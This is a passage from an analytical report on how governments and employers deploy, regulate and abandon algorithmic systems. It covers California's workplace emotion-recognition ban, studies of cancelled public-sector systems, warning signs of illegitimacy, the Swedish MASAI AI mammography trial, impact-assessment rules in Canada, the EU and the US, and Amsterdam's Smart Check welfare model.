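California followed with a narrower law, AB 1883. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists it among that day's new laws. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance*.

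The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and its examples appear in *AB 1883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an April hearing. Call centres for the insurers MetLife and Humana had used software from Cogito (now part of Verint) that prompted workers who did not sound happy or receptive enough. Supervisors then received a report on who had needed the most prompts. The unions worried that such software would misread accents and cultural differences in how people speak.

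Local governments objected that the bill's technologies "conjure images from science fiction" and that vague wording could outlaw ordinary security cameras. Business groups wanted to protect tools that detect shouting or calls for help, spot unsafe driving or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The committee's staff responded to the science fiction comparison by saying that companies such as Affectiva were already selling the technologies. They considered it an open question whether the products worked as advertised.

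The opponents won several concessions. Successive versions collected by CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that lawmakers dropped restrictions on facial recognition, on identifying people by their walk, and on inferring religion, disability or union activity. They also removed a provision that let employees sue. The final text applies only to employees, while the version considered in April also covered independent contractors. The ban on reading emotions survived all of these changes, which suggests that it was the easiest part to defend.

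| | EU, Article 5(1)(f) | California, AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Protects | Workers, job applicants, students | Employees |
| Emotions inferred from written messages | Allowed | Apparently banned |
| Emotions of customers | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety uses | Safety, and some federal aviation and defence work |
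| Maximum penalty | €35 million, or 7% of worldwide turnover if higher | $500 for each violation |

California's law is broader than the EU's in that it covers inferences from any data a surveillance tool collects, including what people write. But it defines an employee as someone the employer already employs, so it does not seem to protect job applicants and would probably not have applied to HireVue.

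The safety exception is the least certain part. In April the bill allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool did not infer emotions or collect neural data. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), omits that condition and says the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". An employer could argue that this lets it read emotions for safety. The same question arises over SmartCap, a headband that measures miners' brain activity to warn of fatigue, because the law forbids collecting neural data but permits surveillance for safety. A court or the state's Labor Commissioner will have to decide how far the exception goes.

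### Why the use survives elsewhere

Both laws protect people in relationships that they cannot easily leave, so the rest of the market remains open. A call centre in the EU may use voice analysis to track its customers' emotions, and an online language course may use emotion detection, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Software that analyses a customer's voice usually records the employee's too. Under the Commission's guidelines, call centres should make sure that they are not tracking their staff's emotions, which depends on how honestly they set up the software.

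Some of the remaining uses require much less scientific support. An advertiser who shows each of two versions of an advertisement to 500 people, and finds that 40% smile at one and 15% at the other, has learned something useful. Polite smiles matter little here, because they are likely to occur in both groups and nobody makes a decision about an individual viewer. The same averaging revealed the pattern in Cowen's 6 million videos.

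Other uses have moved from detecting emotions to detecting physical states. In 2021 Smart Eye, a Swedish company that makes eye-tracking systems for cars, bought Affectiva. Software that warns drowsy drivers tracks their eyelids and gaze, and engineers can test it against lane drifting or measurements of sleepiness. Inferring drowsiness this way is much better founded than inferring anger from a scowl. EU rules now require drowsiness warnings in new cars.

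Sellers have also changed how they describe their products. Amazon's Rekognition service still attaches emotion labels to faces, but Amazon tells customers in its documentation that the labels describe a person's appearance and do not determine how the person feels. This is accurate, and it makes customers responsible for any inference about feelings. In 2024 Wired reported that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, had tested Amazon's software on camera footage of passengers at several stations. Trial documents mentioned using the emotion labels to measure satisfaction and perhaps to increase advertising revenue.

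The passengers were unlikely to complain, because few of them knew about the trials. Unlike England's students in 2020, a passenger whom a camera has labelled unhappy receives no result to object to. The workplace bans happened largely because unions and privacy groups already represented the people affected, and shoppers and travellers have no equivalent organisation.

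## Which warning signs were on record before deployment

Most of the opposition to these systems formed after they were in use. California's unions won limits on emotion recognition years after employers had begun to buy it, and the Dutch childcare scandal became public only after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families. Stopping a system earlier would have spared people a great deal of harm, but only if someone could foresee the problems. Three groups of researchers have collected cases of cancelled systems and studied why their owners abandoned them.

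### Why owners gave up

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, listed 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and government documents, and wrote case studies of 12 systems after interviewing 23 people. In 18 of the 61 cases the authorities had acted pre-emptively, often by banning facial recognition. Of the other 43, three ended during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after the system had gone into use.

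| Reason for the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |

Doubts about effectiveness came first, well ahead of officials' worries about bias, although bias dominated many of the public arguments. The table makes legal action look more powerful than it was in court, because nine of the 19 cases were bans passed by city councils. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded.

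The list depends on what became public, so it would seldom include a city that quietly dropped a useless tool. Some of the police forces counted under pre-emptive bans may have tried the technology before it was banned.

Johnson and colleagues identified six phases in the 40 campaigns they studied, 16 of them outside the United States. The phases can overlap or repeat. Outsiders discover a system or the harm it does, gather evidence, spread the word and argue with the owner. The owner or a higher authority then makes a decision. If the decision is to abandon the system, the last phase covers winding it down and dealing with past harm.

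In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of diet advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorder Association, an American charity. A vice-president of the charity accused the activist of lying, but two days later the charity announced that it was closing the chatbot.

Oregon took much longer to reach a decision. Its Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted the risk of child maltreatment, to help screen calls to its child welfare service. After the Associated Press reported on the tool in 2022, Senator Ron Wyden asked the department about racial bias, and the department decided to stop using the tool two weeks after the story. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, the department did not reopen any closed investigations. Its quick decision after the story is good evidence that publicity matters, but no evidence that the tool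 was biased. Before Wyden's questions, the department already had four years of its own records that it could have used to check for bias.

Johnson and colleagues attribute such differences to seven factors:

- whether people use the system themselves or are subjects of somebody else's decision
- what the owner wants from it
- how many other processes depend on it
- whether the owner gave public notice
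- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether regulators are willing to act

Chatbots are easy to drop because their users can see what is wrong and little else depends on them. Courts can force an unwilling owner to drop a system, but the process is slow. Lawyers for people on Medicaid in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and paid experts more than $40,000 to win a settlement.

The researchers identified these factors by reading case histories and did not measure the effect of each one. They chose cases with plenty of public documents, which favours disputes that attracted journalists. They also counted a product as abandoned if any one customer had dropped it, so their 24 abandonments include PredPol, even though dozens of other police departments had bought it.

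Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies with 2,109 entries and found 91 cases in which the owner had abandoned a system. In 77 of them (85%), the owner abandoned the system after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases, while a shortage of money, staff or computing power contributed to only four.

In a survey, 28 people who worked on AI systems described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Technical problems played a part in 14 of these 17 cases, resource problems in nine, and organisational problems in nine. Only three involved ethical concerns. Respondents said that just one of the 12 abandoned projects was dropped at the deployment stage.

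The survey was small and recruited participants through professional networks, so its percentages would probably change with a larger sample, but the contrast with the database is still too large to dismiss. Journalists write about harm, and they don't cover a team that discovers in its second month that it has no usable data. Public statements can also mislead. Critics attacked Alpaca, a Stanford language model, for spreading misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

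### Seven signs and seven deployers

The cases in earlier sections suggest seven features that a reviewer might treat as warning signs. The table gives one example of each.

| Sign | Example | Who raised it, and when | What the deployer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy in place of the real target | Robodebt's averaged pay | Government lawyers, late 2014, before launch | Went ahead and left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
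| No sound trial of the outcome | Behaviour detection at US airports | Federal auditors, 2013, six years after launch | Rejected the finding and continued |
| Evidence only from the seller or designer | Operation LASER in Los Angeles | The police inspector general, 2019, more than seven years after launch | Ended the programme a month later |
| No useful action after a flag | Chicago's list of likely homicide victims | RAND's evaluators, 2016, three years after launch | Disputed the findings and kept a revised list until 2019 |
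| Affected people not consulted | Pittsburgh's crime forecasts | University students, after October 2018, at least 20 months after launch | Ended the programme in 2020 |
| Secrecy | Bail scores in Massachusetts | A state commission, before adoption | Left the scores out of its bail reform |
| Function creep | COMPAS scores before trial in Broward County | Flores and colleagues, 2016, years after launch | Had already scored 11,757 people awaiting trial in two years |

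Only the Robodebt and Massachusetts warnings came before launch, but in most of the other cases the facts behind the warning were available from the start. Los Angeles knew that it had hired the designers of LASER to evaluate it. Chicago's commanders had almost no instructions, and noticing this did not require a year of crime data. In Pittsburgh, the students filed a public records request, which showed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods it was policing.

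Function creep is harder to foresee because it depends on how people later use a system. In the Broward County case, the warning came from researchers defending COMPAS.

A product that looks medical can also rely on a poor proxy. Several hundred American hospitals used a model from the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target, and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients, but only after independent investigators had compared the model's predictions with patient outcomes and found flaws.

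Some governments acted on the warnings. Besides Massachusetts, Redden and colleagues describe Los Angeles County, which piloted a risk score for child welfare and dropped it because officials could not see how each variable affected a family's score. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a crime-forecasting system called PRECOBS for four years, invited an outside review and decided against adopting it. New Zealand's social development minister dropped a plan to predict child abuse after critics objected.

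From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud automatically and left them to prove their innocence. It kept the software running for two years despite known errors, while people it had wrongly accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. The agency stopped under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit, and in 2017 the legislature required staff to make fraud findings themselves.

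### Did the experts miss the signs?

When a system fails publicly, it is tempting to say that nobody could have known. The record supports this for some problems.

Nobody could have known in 2011 how Kentucky's judges would respond to bail scores, because that depended on people's habits under a new law. Lauren Rhue's comparison of basketball players' photographs required finished emotion recognition products to test. The proofs about unequal error rates date from 2016, 18 years after COMPAS, though a statistician could have worked out the few lines of algebra in 1998. But nobody had shown officials why the result mattered in a courtroom.

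Other written warnings did not reach the people making the decision. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt without seeing the legal advice against it. PredPol did not send its police customers the 2018 study that predicted unequal patrols in Indianapolis. Bristol's criminal exploitation model, which the council dates from 2019, still used inputs that Cardiff University researchers had described in 2018 as possible proxies for poverty. It is unclear whether anyone in Bristol had read that warning.

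In the remaining cases, decision-makers heard the warning and discounted it. Robodebt's managers had pilot results implying that most of their debts would probably be wrong. Brant Fries says Arkansas officials ignored his advice on how to introduce the home-care algorithm. This also happens in business. One respondent to Chappidi and Singh's survey had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might invent some of them, but the client went ahead because it wanted an AI solution.

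Experts saw the warning signs in Robodebt, although the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the scheme lawful in 2017, after officials had misled the office. In the other cases, it is partly true that experts missed the signs. Emotion researchers disagreed among themselves, and many criminal justice specialists had good reason to think that formulas predicted better than people did.

More often, the expert who saw the problem worked in a different field from the people building the system. Lawyers identified the flaw in averaging, auditors noticed that airport officers applied different standards, and psychologists doubted that a scowl meant anger. An agency that checked only whether its software ran correctly would have missed these warnings.

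### Why a warning is easy to ignore

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

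Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's dilemma. Early forecasts of a technology's effects fail, and the technology is difficult to change once other things depend on it. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee the effects of leaded petrol and air pollution. By the time people understood them, cities and industries had grown up around the car.

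Croy argues that Collingridge exaggerated how little people know about a new technology's effects, because most technologies are partly predictable. An electric car in 1990, for instance, had far fewer unknown consequences than a car in 1908. If he is right, deployers have less of an excuse. Genus and Stirling take a related idea from Collingridge himself, that knowledge of similar past decisions can help avoid big mistakes even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will behave. For example, a welfare agency that buys fraud software today can find out what happened in Michigan, even though it does not know the software's error rate.

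Warnings go unread partly because the evidence available early in a project concerns other systems in other places. A manager can sincerely say that Michigan's software was different, and usually nobody is responsible for showing that the difference matters. The ignorance Collingridge described is then the decision-maker's own, because the relevant knowledge is already in an audit report or another country's court records.

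Technologies become harder to control once they are established, which helps explain why people discount warnings they have heard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology gains constituencies with an interest in keeping it. In public administration, these can form before a system affects anyone. The Australian government had budgeted for Robodebt's savings before it launched the scheme, so anyone who objected to income averaging was also objecting to the budget. Arkansas and other states had to find a new way to allocate care when courts ruled against their algorithms.

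Collingridge's main remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. England's exam model was corrigible, partly by luck, because teachers' grades could replace it. Croy objects that such fallbacks cost money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on them without forecasting how bad the mistakes will be. The objection to Collingridge's theory is fair, but it does little to excuse Robodebt, because the pilot had provided such a forecast.

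### The signs in systems that nobody cancelled

All the evidence so far comes from systems that ran into trouble, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to see warning signs in hindsight. For example, secrecy was common among the cancelled systems, but it may be just as common among systems that nobody objects to.

Studying only the systems that failed can make a common trait look like a warning sign. Suppose a government runs 1,000 systems, and 100 of them later lose public acceptance. It had kept 80 of those 100 secret, along with 540 of the 900 that people continued to accept. Someone who studies only the 100 failures finds secrecy in 80% of them, which looks like a strong sign. But an official who treated secrecy as a warning would flag 620 systems, and only about 13% of them would lose acceptance. Picking systems at random would do nearly as well, at 10%. Like a risk score, a warning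 sign has a precision and a false positive rate, and neither can be calculated from a list of failures alone.

None of the three studies can fill this gap. The incident database exists to record controversies, and Redden and colleagues looked only for cancellations. Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems that were still in use, but critics had campaigned against all of them.

Cancellation is also a poor test of whether a warning was right. At least two of the seven signs would apply to Pittsburgh's crime forecasts, because the city neither announced the pilot nor consulted residents. A controlled experiment there had good results for both violence and arrests, but the council banned predictive policing in September 2020. Pittsburgh would therefore count as a success for the signs as predictors of cancellation, but it might be a false alarm about harm.

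Sweden's use of AI to read mammograms is a fairer test, because people have accepted it and a mistake can do serious damage.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms. Two radiologists normally read each one, a heavy workload because breast radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could safely replace some of that reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or more, but a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back.

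A computer assigned each mammogram at random to this procedure or to the usual two readers. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, and a method that misses more tumours should eventually lead to more interval diagnoses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women.

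| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial set out to show that AI support would raise the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The best estimate was a rate 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed fairly narrowly, but the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists did 44% less reading. Many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI support by the time the final results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

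The seven signs give a mixed verdict on this application.

| Sign | Does it apply to MASAI? |
|---|---|
| A proxy in place of the real target | Partly. The software learned from biopsy results, but finding a cancer does not always help the patient |
| No sound trial of the outcome | No |
| Evidence only from the seller or designer | No. A cancer charity and public bodies paid for the trial |
| No useful action after a flag | No. Doctors can examine, biopsy and treat |
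| Affected people not consulted | Partly. Women received information and could opt out |
| Secrecy | Partly. The trial protocol is public, but a patient cannot follow how the software reached a score |
| Function creep | Not in the trial, but possible afterwards |

If every "partly" counted as a warning, MASAI would have shown three of the seven signs before any women took part. Those signs would have been a reasonable basis for asking questions, but not for stopping it. In the early safety analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. Some of these cancers would never have harmed the patient, so finding them can lead to needless treatment.

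The consent arrangements were also fairly thin. The ethics authority waived written consent, and women received invitation letters and text messages about the study. Only 127 of 80,160 opted out, which could mean that almost everyone approved or that few people read the letter closely. People cannot object to a system they do not know about, as was the case for passengers filmed at British railway stations, so few refusals are by themselves weak evidence of legitimacy.

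The trial's independence had limits too. One member of the team headed Norway's screening programme, which had a research agreement with the maker of Transpara, and another had advised a medical equipment company. By contrast, PredPol's founders were among the researchers testing their own product. Disqualifying everyone with a link to industry would leave few people who know how to run such a trial.

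MASAI differs from the disputed systems much more in its sound trials, independent evidence and useful response than in openness or consultation. The history of mammography also supports giving weight to trials. Hospitals had used older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and researchers found that it increased false positives and costs. Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified. The patients, images and purpose were the same, so the new software's better reputation is probably due partly to its performance as well as to people's trust in doctors.

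MASAI is only one success, however, and it differs from the other cases in a way that the seven signs do not cover. About 28% of the women called back by radiologists in the AI group had cancer, slightly below the 30% precision of the invented court score in the first section. Roughly seven in ten of the women called back therefore went through an anxious wait although they did not have cancer, yet few people would call the screening programme unjust for that reason. A false alarm in screening leads to more tests, and the woman and the hospital both want to know whether she has cancer. A false alarm from a fraud model or a crime forecast brings an accusation or a visit from the police, and the agency gains from acting on it while the innocent person only loses. Whether a flag serves the person flagged might be a better sign than several in the table, although choosing it after seeing the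 results is the kind of hindsight that the comparison was meant to test.

Even in breast screening, acceptance depends on who makes the decision. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, interviewed 16 women during another Swedish trial, and most saw AI as a help to radiologists, not a replacement. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, a study of Australian women, reports that surveys in several countries have found general support for AI in breast screening, but less support in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy for AI working alone. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that women of screening age there generally would not trust a reading by AI, and that most wanted radiologists to work without it. The technology is much the same in all these places,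 so its performance cannot explain the difference.

MASAI also did not settle whether the software works equally well for everyone. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not make the comparison by race that caused so much trouble for COMPAS. EDITH, a British trial with 660,000 women, plans to examine accuracy by ethnicity, age and social background, and to study why some women opt out, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*.

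The most likely form of function creep in Sweden would be to let the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, which researchers have already suggested. The medical case for it is reasonable. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 in the MASAI safety analysis, screening found only six cancers, so a radiologist would have to read about 5,000 such images to find one. But a radiologist read every image in MASAI, so its results cannot show how many more cancers the programme would miss without one. Women who accepted AI as a second opinion could also fairly say that nobody had asked them about this use.

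## Assessments before deployment, 2018 to 2026, and how they could detect a loss of legitimacy

A deployment assessment is a structured review, done before a system is used, of whether and how an organisation should use it. In 2018 the AI Now Institute urged American public agencies to carry out such reviews, modelled partly on the environmental studies governments require before building a motorway. It wanted agencies to publish the results and take public comments before committing to a system. Canada, the European Union and the US federal government have since adopted versions of the idea. Their rules require officials to look for risks to privacy, fairness and legal rights, but give them little reason to find out whether people accept the system's use.

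### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments have been subject to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, for software that makes or supports decisions about people. It does this at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final version. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the points available for each part.

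| Part | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: project | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: system | 9 | 17 |
| Risk: algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: impact on people | 20 | 52 |
| Risk: data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Safeguards: consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards: data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All safeguard questions** | **41** | **77** |

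The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project at one of four impact levels, and the level determines the department's duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

A project that scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, is at level III. A human must then make the final decision in each case, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Enough safeguards lower the score to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II. The software may then decide without direct human involvement, and the directive requires no special approval, though the department must still notify the public and have at least one expert review the system.

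The four questions on consultation are the closest to legitimacy. A department that scores zero on them can still earn 67 of the 77 safeguard points, or 87%, and get the full reduction. The instructions also tell officials to choose the option with the fewest points when they do not know the answer to a question. A team that has never looked into how its system affects disabled people can therefore get a lower risk score than a team that looked and found a problem.

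No score automatically leads to refusal, but a project at level IV, the highest, needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that could refuse it. The department must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage, which is sensible, although legal advice at that stage did not stop Robodebt.

### How officials fill it in

A completed form shows how much the result depends on the person answering. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model for the unemployment benefit programme, which receives about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate someone's benefit. The model would predict which old requests would not change the payment, so that staff could close them. The project scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire and was rated level I.

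The department answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including the one about why the effects on people's rights and dignity would be small. It answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had all lost work. It had consulted nobody outside the federal government. It stated both that the model would exchange data with other IT systems and that the information stayed in a closed system with no connection to any other. A reviewer would probably have noticed the contradiction, but level I projects do not require a reviewer.

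The project itself may well have been reasonable. Staff would check a random sample of the closed requests, and anyone who inquired would get a full recalculation. According to the department, the model was 90% accurate at identifying requests that changed nothing. Some of the remaining 10% could come from people owed money who would not know to inquire.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares another assessment with what applicants were saying. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity. The department rated the system level II overall and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", because the software can find an applicant eligible but only an officer can refuse one. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions invited a long answer. The researchers then read posts from five Reddit forums about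 moving to Canada. One post described a friend who had been refused a transit visa for lack of funds, although he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Another came from a pregnant applicant whose parents had been refused visas and who needed their help when the baby came.

The posts are not evidence that the software treated anybody unfairly, because Reddit users are not typical applicants, only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas, and officers, not the software, made the refusals. But the posts suggest that the department measured too little. Software that decides who waits can make someone lose a job offer or go without a parent's help at a birth, even if it never refuses anybody.

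### The European and American rules

The EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on organisations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, the sorting of job applications and credit scoring as examples. Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental-rights assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation must set out:

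- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee it
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organisation then notifies the national regulator, which does not have to approve anything. The list does not cover whether the people affected agree. The Act's preamble suggests involving their representatives, but Article 27 does not require it.

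The older General Data Protection Regulation has more force. An organisation must assess risky uses of personal data and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned. If it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the use.

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as these to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. A welfare office that buys a fraud model in early 2027 will not yet have to do the assessment.

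American federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the cost, and the findings of a reviewer inside the agency who did not work on the system. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train the people who use it and give those affected a way to appeal.

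The memo contains the clearest stopping rule of the three. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the system, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if following it would seriously impede a critical operation. The memo requires agencies to seek feedback from users and the public only where appropriate. The Biden administration's version, which the memo replaced, told agencies not to use a system if the feedback convinced them that it would do more harm than good.

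| | Canada | EU, Article 27 | US, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the assessment | The department | The organisation using the system | The agency |
| Must it ask the people affected? | No, but consultation earns points | No | Where appropriate |
| What could lead to a "no" | A senior official or ministers withhold approval, at levels III and IV | A data protection authority forbids the use, under separate law | The agency fails to meet a minimum practice and gets no waiver |

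None of these rules gives the people affected a vote. They also cover only some of the organisations in this history. M-25-21 does not apply to state prisons, state Medicaid programmes or city police.

### California's empty list

Officials can assess only the systems they recognise as high-risk. A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of the automated systems that state agencies use to help make decisions about matters such as housing, education, jobs, health care and criminal justice. In the first round, 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Those that replied included the prison department and the unemployment agency, whose fraud detection had paused payments to 600,000 people between Christmas 2020 and New Year, according to LAist.

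The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems in use, several of them for years. Prisons use the COMPAS risk score, another risk score, and a tool that recommends sanctions for parole violations. The California State University uses Proctorio, which watches students through a webcam during exams, and Turnitin's AI-writing detector. The unemployment agency uses fraud-detection software from Thomson Reuters.

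The department attributes the difference to its method in the second round, when it questioned agencies about their answers and met with those that reported something. Each agency still decides whether a system counts. Six other agencies reported systems and then withdrew them, and these withdrawals look mostly fair, since they included a cybersecurity tool and software for studying traffic. But the first inventory shows that self-reporting can fail completely even if nobody lies, because an official who thinks of a score as advice can honestly conclude that it doesn't make decisions.

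The second inventory is more useful because it records how people can challenge each system. According to the prison department, COMPAS mainly identifies the programmes a prisoner needs, while the other score, the California Static Risk Assessment, is the main predictor of reoffending. A prisoner with the top score, 5, cannot join the state's community reentry programmes and faces the strictest parole supervision. The department cannot change an automated score. A prisoner who disputes one must write to the county that reported the criminal record, which can correct an error in the record but has no say over how the formula uses accurate information. In its entry, the unemployment agency promises a thorough analysis if staff detect bias, but describes no test for detecting it.

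In November 2025, Canada published a register of 409 AI systems across its government. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that the register describes the technology but leaves out much of what staff do with it, and they call the result "visibility without contestability".

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more than any of these rules would have required. In 2019 its welfare department began work on Smart Check, a model for deciding which benefit applications to investigate. More than half of the city's investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

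The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff could see how much each fact had added to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. Three more employees would look at a flagged case before anyone refused it. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved.

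The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After hearing from the council, the city removed some variables, including age, and continued the experiment.

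The first bias tests went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results, which depend on how one measures bias.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
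| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged foreign applicants by the first three measures and Dutch ones by the last. As with COMPAS, the groups' base rates differed, so a single score could not satisfy every measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. Its data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training, which almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the new version was about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

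In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Bias had returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

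The model overestimated how many applicants needed investigation because more than half of its training cases had needed it, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off would have corrected this. The bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged one in ten of them, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The pilot was also too small to show that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and wanted another 12 months of testing.

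Defenders of the process say it worked because the city tested a model on a small scale, found that it fell short and stopped within months, while the Dutch tax authority had accused parents for years. Critics reply that the city spent four years and half a million euros on something its own advisers had told it not to build. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who reviewed the project for the city, thought it was a bad idea that no technical adjustment could fix.

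The critics have the stronger argument, even though the Participation Council did not predict the result. It had feared discrimination, but hardly against Dutch citizens. Its main objections were that the scheme was disproportionate and that recipients did not trust the city with it, and these would have applied just as much to a model that passed every test. The city had these objections to the scheme's legitimacy in March 2022 but kept investigating whether the model was biased.

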